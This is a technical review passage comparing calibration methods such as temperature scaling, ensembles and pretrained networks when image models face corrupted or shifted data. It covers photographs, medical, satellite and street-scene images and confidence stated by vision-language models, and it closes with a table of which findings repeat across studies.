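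For TS, the effect follows from the mathematics. With β = 1/T as before, a texture image with logits z₁ to z_K adds this to the slope of the NLL:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(\beta)\,z_k-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_k$$

The first term is an average of the logits that gives more weight to larger ones, and the second is their plain average. The difference is positive for every β above zero unless all the logits are equal, so each texture image pushes β down and the temperature up. Fitting TS with unrelated images therefore only raises its temperature, and the content of those images matters only through their logits. That may be why textures worked even for mammograms.

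The earlier two-class network had a logit gap of 4 and an accuracy of 0.90 on clean images. Suppose we add one unrelated image for every ten clean images, and the unrelated images also produce a gap of 4. The best confidence is then (0.90 + 0.1 × 0.5)/1.1 = 0.864, and T rises from 1.82 to 2.17. The errors below are confidence minus accuracy.

| Images | Accuracy | Error, fitted on clean images | Error, with 10% unrelated images |
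|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0 | −0.036 |
| Mild corruption | 0.70 | +0.139 | +0.100 |
| Severe corruption | 0.55 | +0.248 | +0.210 |

In real networks tested on Living17, Entity30, RETINA, CameLyon and CXR, better calibration under shift also tended to come with worse calibration on the original data, especially after the calibration method was fitted with unrelated images.

The researchers recommend making the unrelated set about 10% as large as the ordinary calibration set. They chose this size by comparing results on the test data, so it may suit their eight tasks better than a new task. The method also uses no information about how severe the coming shift will be. How much it lowers confidence depends on the number of unrelated images and the network's logits on them.

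Density-aware calibration (DAC) did less well under natural shift than on corrupted photographs, where the paper that introduced it reported a lower ECE in every combination tested. Under natural shift, it clearly helped on EMBED, hurt on CameLyon with some calibrators, and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and CXR. This may be because a new scanner or stain moves images away from the training data without causing many more errors, but the natural-shift study did not test this.

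### Training losses, pretraining and ensembles

The researchers also compared five training losses. Two were ordinary NLL and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The other three used label smoothing, entropy regularisation (a reward for spreading probability more evenly), or both.

Without post-hoc calibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, and half the ECE of ordinary training on Living17 and Entity30. Neither technique worked as consistently on its own. After post-hoc calibration, no loss was consistently better than the ordinary one, so there is little reason to change the training loss if the model will be calibrated afterwards.

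The networks described so far were trained from scratch, starting with random weights. The researchers also fine-tuned foundation models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. The fine-tuned networks were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, even when those used EBS. In a separate comparison, a vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2 was also better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so the advantage did not come from size alone.

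Fine-tuned networks still benefited from calibration. On six of the eight datasets, temperature scaling with unrelated images gave the best calibration averaged across in-domain and shifted data.

The advice changes for ensembles. The researchers averaged random groups of three networks and applied TS to each network before averaging or to the average itself. Scaling the average gave better calibration on the original data on five datasets, as expected from the earlier argument about underconfidence. But scaling each network first, which leaves the ensemble less confident, gave a lower ECE under shift on every dataset.

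Including unrelated images when fitting the members often worsened the ensemble's calibration, even under shift. Averaging the members and fitting them with unrelated images both lower confidence, so together they probably lower it too far. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary TS applied to each model before averaging.

### Satellite images under simulated cloud

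Pretraining on images from the target domain does not guarantee robust calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* tested eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven pretrained on general photographs and one untrained baseline. For each of four datasets, the researchers froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its features, and fitted temperature scaling on 400 clean images.

On clean images, the satellite-pretrained and general networks had almost the same average ECE, 0.034 and 0.038. At cloud severity 3, the averages rose to 0.40 and 0.24. The satellite group had the higher average ECE under all three corruptions at all five severities. But the groups also differed in architecture, size and training methods, so the pretraining images may not be the cause of the gap.

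TS hardly changed these averages because it helped some networks and harmed others. At cloud severity 3, it raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite group and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general group, while the change for individual networks ranged from −0.066 to +0.069.

Almost every network was overconfident on cloudy images. A temperature above 1 would have lowered their ECE, so a rise in ECE after TS suggests that the temperature fitted on clean images was below 1. This matches the earlier pattern in which TS harms networks that are underconfident on clean data, although the study does not report the fitted temperatures.

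At severity 5, TS raised the average ECE but lowered the average NLL. The per-network results explain most of this disagreement:

| Network | ECE without TS | Change in ECE | Change in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi (satellite) | 0.70 | −0.057 | −4.94 |
| OLMo-Base (satellite) | 0.62 | −0.025 | −0.88 |
| ConvNeXt-L (general) | 0.52 | +0.001 | −0.49 |
| Panopticon (satellite) | 0.35 | +0.039 | +0.90 |
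| Swin-Tiny (general) | 0.32 | +0.083 | +0.52 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.50 | +0.010 | −0.31 |
| Average without Prithvi | 0.49 | +0.014 | −0.01 |

Nearly all the average improvement in NLL came from Prithvi. For 13 of the 16 networks, ECE and NLL moved in the same direction. The averages conflict because ECE cannot exceed 1, while NLL has no upper limit, so one network can dominate its average.

The measures can also disagree for a single network if a few extremely confident mistakes dominate its NLL, as the earlier example with two groups of predictions showed.

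The researchers tried two other methods. Ensembles of five linear classifiers lowered the ECE at severity 3 by an average of 0.024, but most of the error remained. All five used the same frozen features, so their predictions could differ much less than those of five separately trained networks. A Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over possible classifiers, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud when it replaced the linear classifier. However, it tripled the ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108, and was harder to fit.

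Sending uncertain cases to a person did not solve the problem either. As the cloud became more severe, the gain in accuracy from setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions fell towards zero. At severity 5, average accuracy was 0.15.

### Segmentation of street scenes

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) fitted calibrators on 50 clean street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and tested them on 400 others. They applied one of five corruptions (noise, blur, brightness, compression or fog) to each test image, in a mild and a strong version.

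The calibrators were applied to an ensemble of five networks. For the results in the table, the networks' logits were averaged before calibration. The Dice score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, and higher is better.

| Calibrator | NLL, clean | NLL, strong corruption | ECE, strong corruption | Dice, strong corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.893 | 0.124 | 70.2% |
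| TS | 0.338 | 0.686 | 0.071 | 70.2% |
| ETS | 0.338 | 0.686 | 0.071 | 70.2% |
| Local TS | 0.342 | 0.656 | 0.063 | 70.2% |
| Matrix scaling | 0.404 | 0.949 | 0.110 | 64.4% |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.324 | 0.757 | 0.082 | 63.6% |
| Order-preserving class-specific scaling | 0.339 | 0.698 | 0.073 | 70.2% |

Local temperature scaling uses a small network to predict a temperature for each pixel. Dirichlet calibration is matrix scaling applied to log-probabilities. The last method fits a separate matrix for each predicted class but keeps the classes in the same order.

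Dirichlet calibration had the lowest NLL in the table on clean images, but TS, ETS and local TS did better under strong corruption. When the ensemble averaged probabilities instead, TS and ETS had the lowest NLL (0.653) and ECE (0.062) of the methods tested. The more flexible calibrators again lost their advantage on corrupted data. Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration also changed predictions and lowered the Dice score by about six percentage points. Kirscher and colleagues did not test isotonic regression or splines on this task.

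Matrix scaling can also give different corrected probabilities to two pixels whose original probabilities are identical. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can change the output of matrix scaling if the rows of the matrix have different sums. Using log-probabilities as input removes this problem, and TS and ETS never have it. In these tests, Dirichlet calibration did better than ordinary matrix scaling on every calibration measure, both on clean images and under strong corruption.

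TS held up worse under mild corruption when measured by ECE than by NLL. The corruption raised the uncalibrated ECE only from 0.058 to 0.062, but more than tripled the ECE after TS, from 0.012 to 0.038. TS lowered NLL by 0.096 on clean images and by 0.099 under mild corruption.

### Confidence that a model states in words

A vision-language model answers questions about images in text, so a user can ask it to state its confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, which have about two billion parameters each. The models answered multiple-choice questions about 100 food photographs, with six kinds of degradation at three severities.

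Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition. Its accuracy on clean images was 0.99, so it was underconfident there, and TS gave T = 0.50. This raised a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.988 and cut the clean ECE from 0.090 to 0.002.

The same temperature lowered the ECE in 13 of the 18 degraded conditions and raised it in five. The worst was severe low light, where accuracy was only 0.22 and the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756. The harm came from raising the nearly constant confidence from 0.90 to 0.988, which helps only if accuracy is above about 0.94. In all five harmful conditions, accuracy was 0.93 or lower. Ferdous explains that rescaling a nearly constant number can't add information about which answers are wrong. This is true, but a temperature above 1 would still have lowered the ECE in severe low light.

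The average probability that Qwen2-VL gave to the words of its answer was a better guide to errors than its stated confidence. Under the strongest glare, a correct answer had a higher average word probability than a wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 69% for stated confidence. In severe low light, the word-probability figure fell to 62%, which was not clearly better than chance. SmolVLM showed a similar but weaker pattern, and rarely stated a confidence at all. Ferdous did not apply TS to the word probabilities, and each condition had only about 100 images, so this is a small test of TS.

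### Does the network's architecture matter?

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, and architecture appeared to be a major influence on calibration under shift. As ImageNet-C corruptions became stronger, calibration worsened more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, two families without convolutions, than for the others. This held before and after TS. Larger networks were also better calibrated under shift, but slightly worse calibrated on clean images.

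The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration on clean data. For one ResNet-based network, pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images gave ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues therefore suggested that architecture explained much of the difference in calibration between model families.

Newer results support this only in part. In the satellite study, the general-purpose ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, had almost the same ECE at cloud severity 3 (0.27 and 0.28). Under sensor noise of the same severity, the transformer had a higher ECE than the ResNet (0.59 against 0.44). These networks were frozen, unlike most of those in the 2021 study, which may affect the comparison.

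The 2025 natural-shift study also found that larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. Its finding that pretraining helps is compatible with the 2021 results of Minderer and colleagues, because it compared networks with and without pretraining, while they compared different amounts of pretraining.

Minderer and colleagues also found that the architectures with the best clean calibration were the best calibrated under shift. In the satellite study, the rankings on clean and cloudy images were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 at cloud severity 3. However, all 16 clean ECEs were between 0.020 and 0.064, so much of the clean ranking may be due to chance. Either way, a small difference in clean ECE is a poor reason to prefer one network for degraded images.

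### Which findings repeat

The table separates results that recur in different settings from those that depend on one study or conflict with other evidence.

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Flexible calibrators lose some or all of their advantage over TS and ETS under corruption | Repeated: corrupted photographs and street scenes |
| TS can do harm when the network is underconfident on clean data | Repeated: photographs, X-rays, a graph network and stated confidence, and probably satellite images |
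| Lowering confidence to prepare for shift can worsen calibration on clean data | Repeated: noisy calibration images and unrelated images |
| Scaling ensemble members before averaging helps under shift | One direct comparison, on eight datasets |
| Unrelated calibration images help single networks but often harm ensembles | One study, on eight datasets |
| Satellite pretraining goes with more overconfidence under corruption | One study, with several possible causes |
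| DAC improves calibration under shift | Mixed: consistent on corrupted photographs, but not under natural shift |
| Networks without convolutions stay better calibrated under shift | Mixed: clear in 2021, but not in the satellite study |
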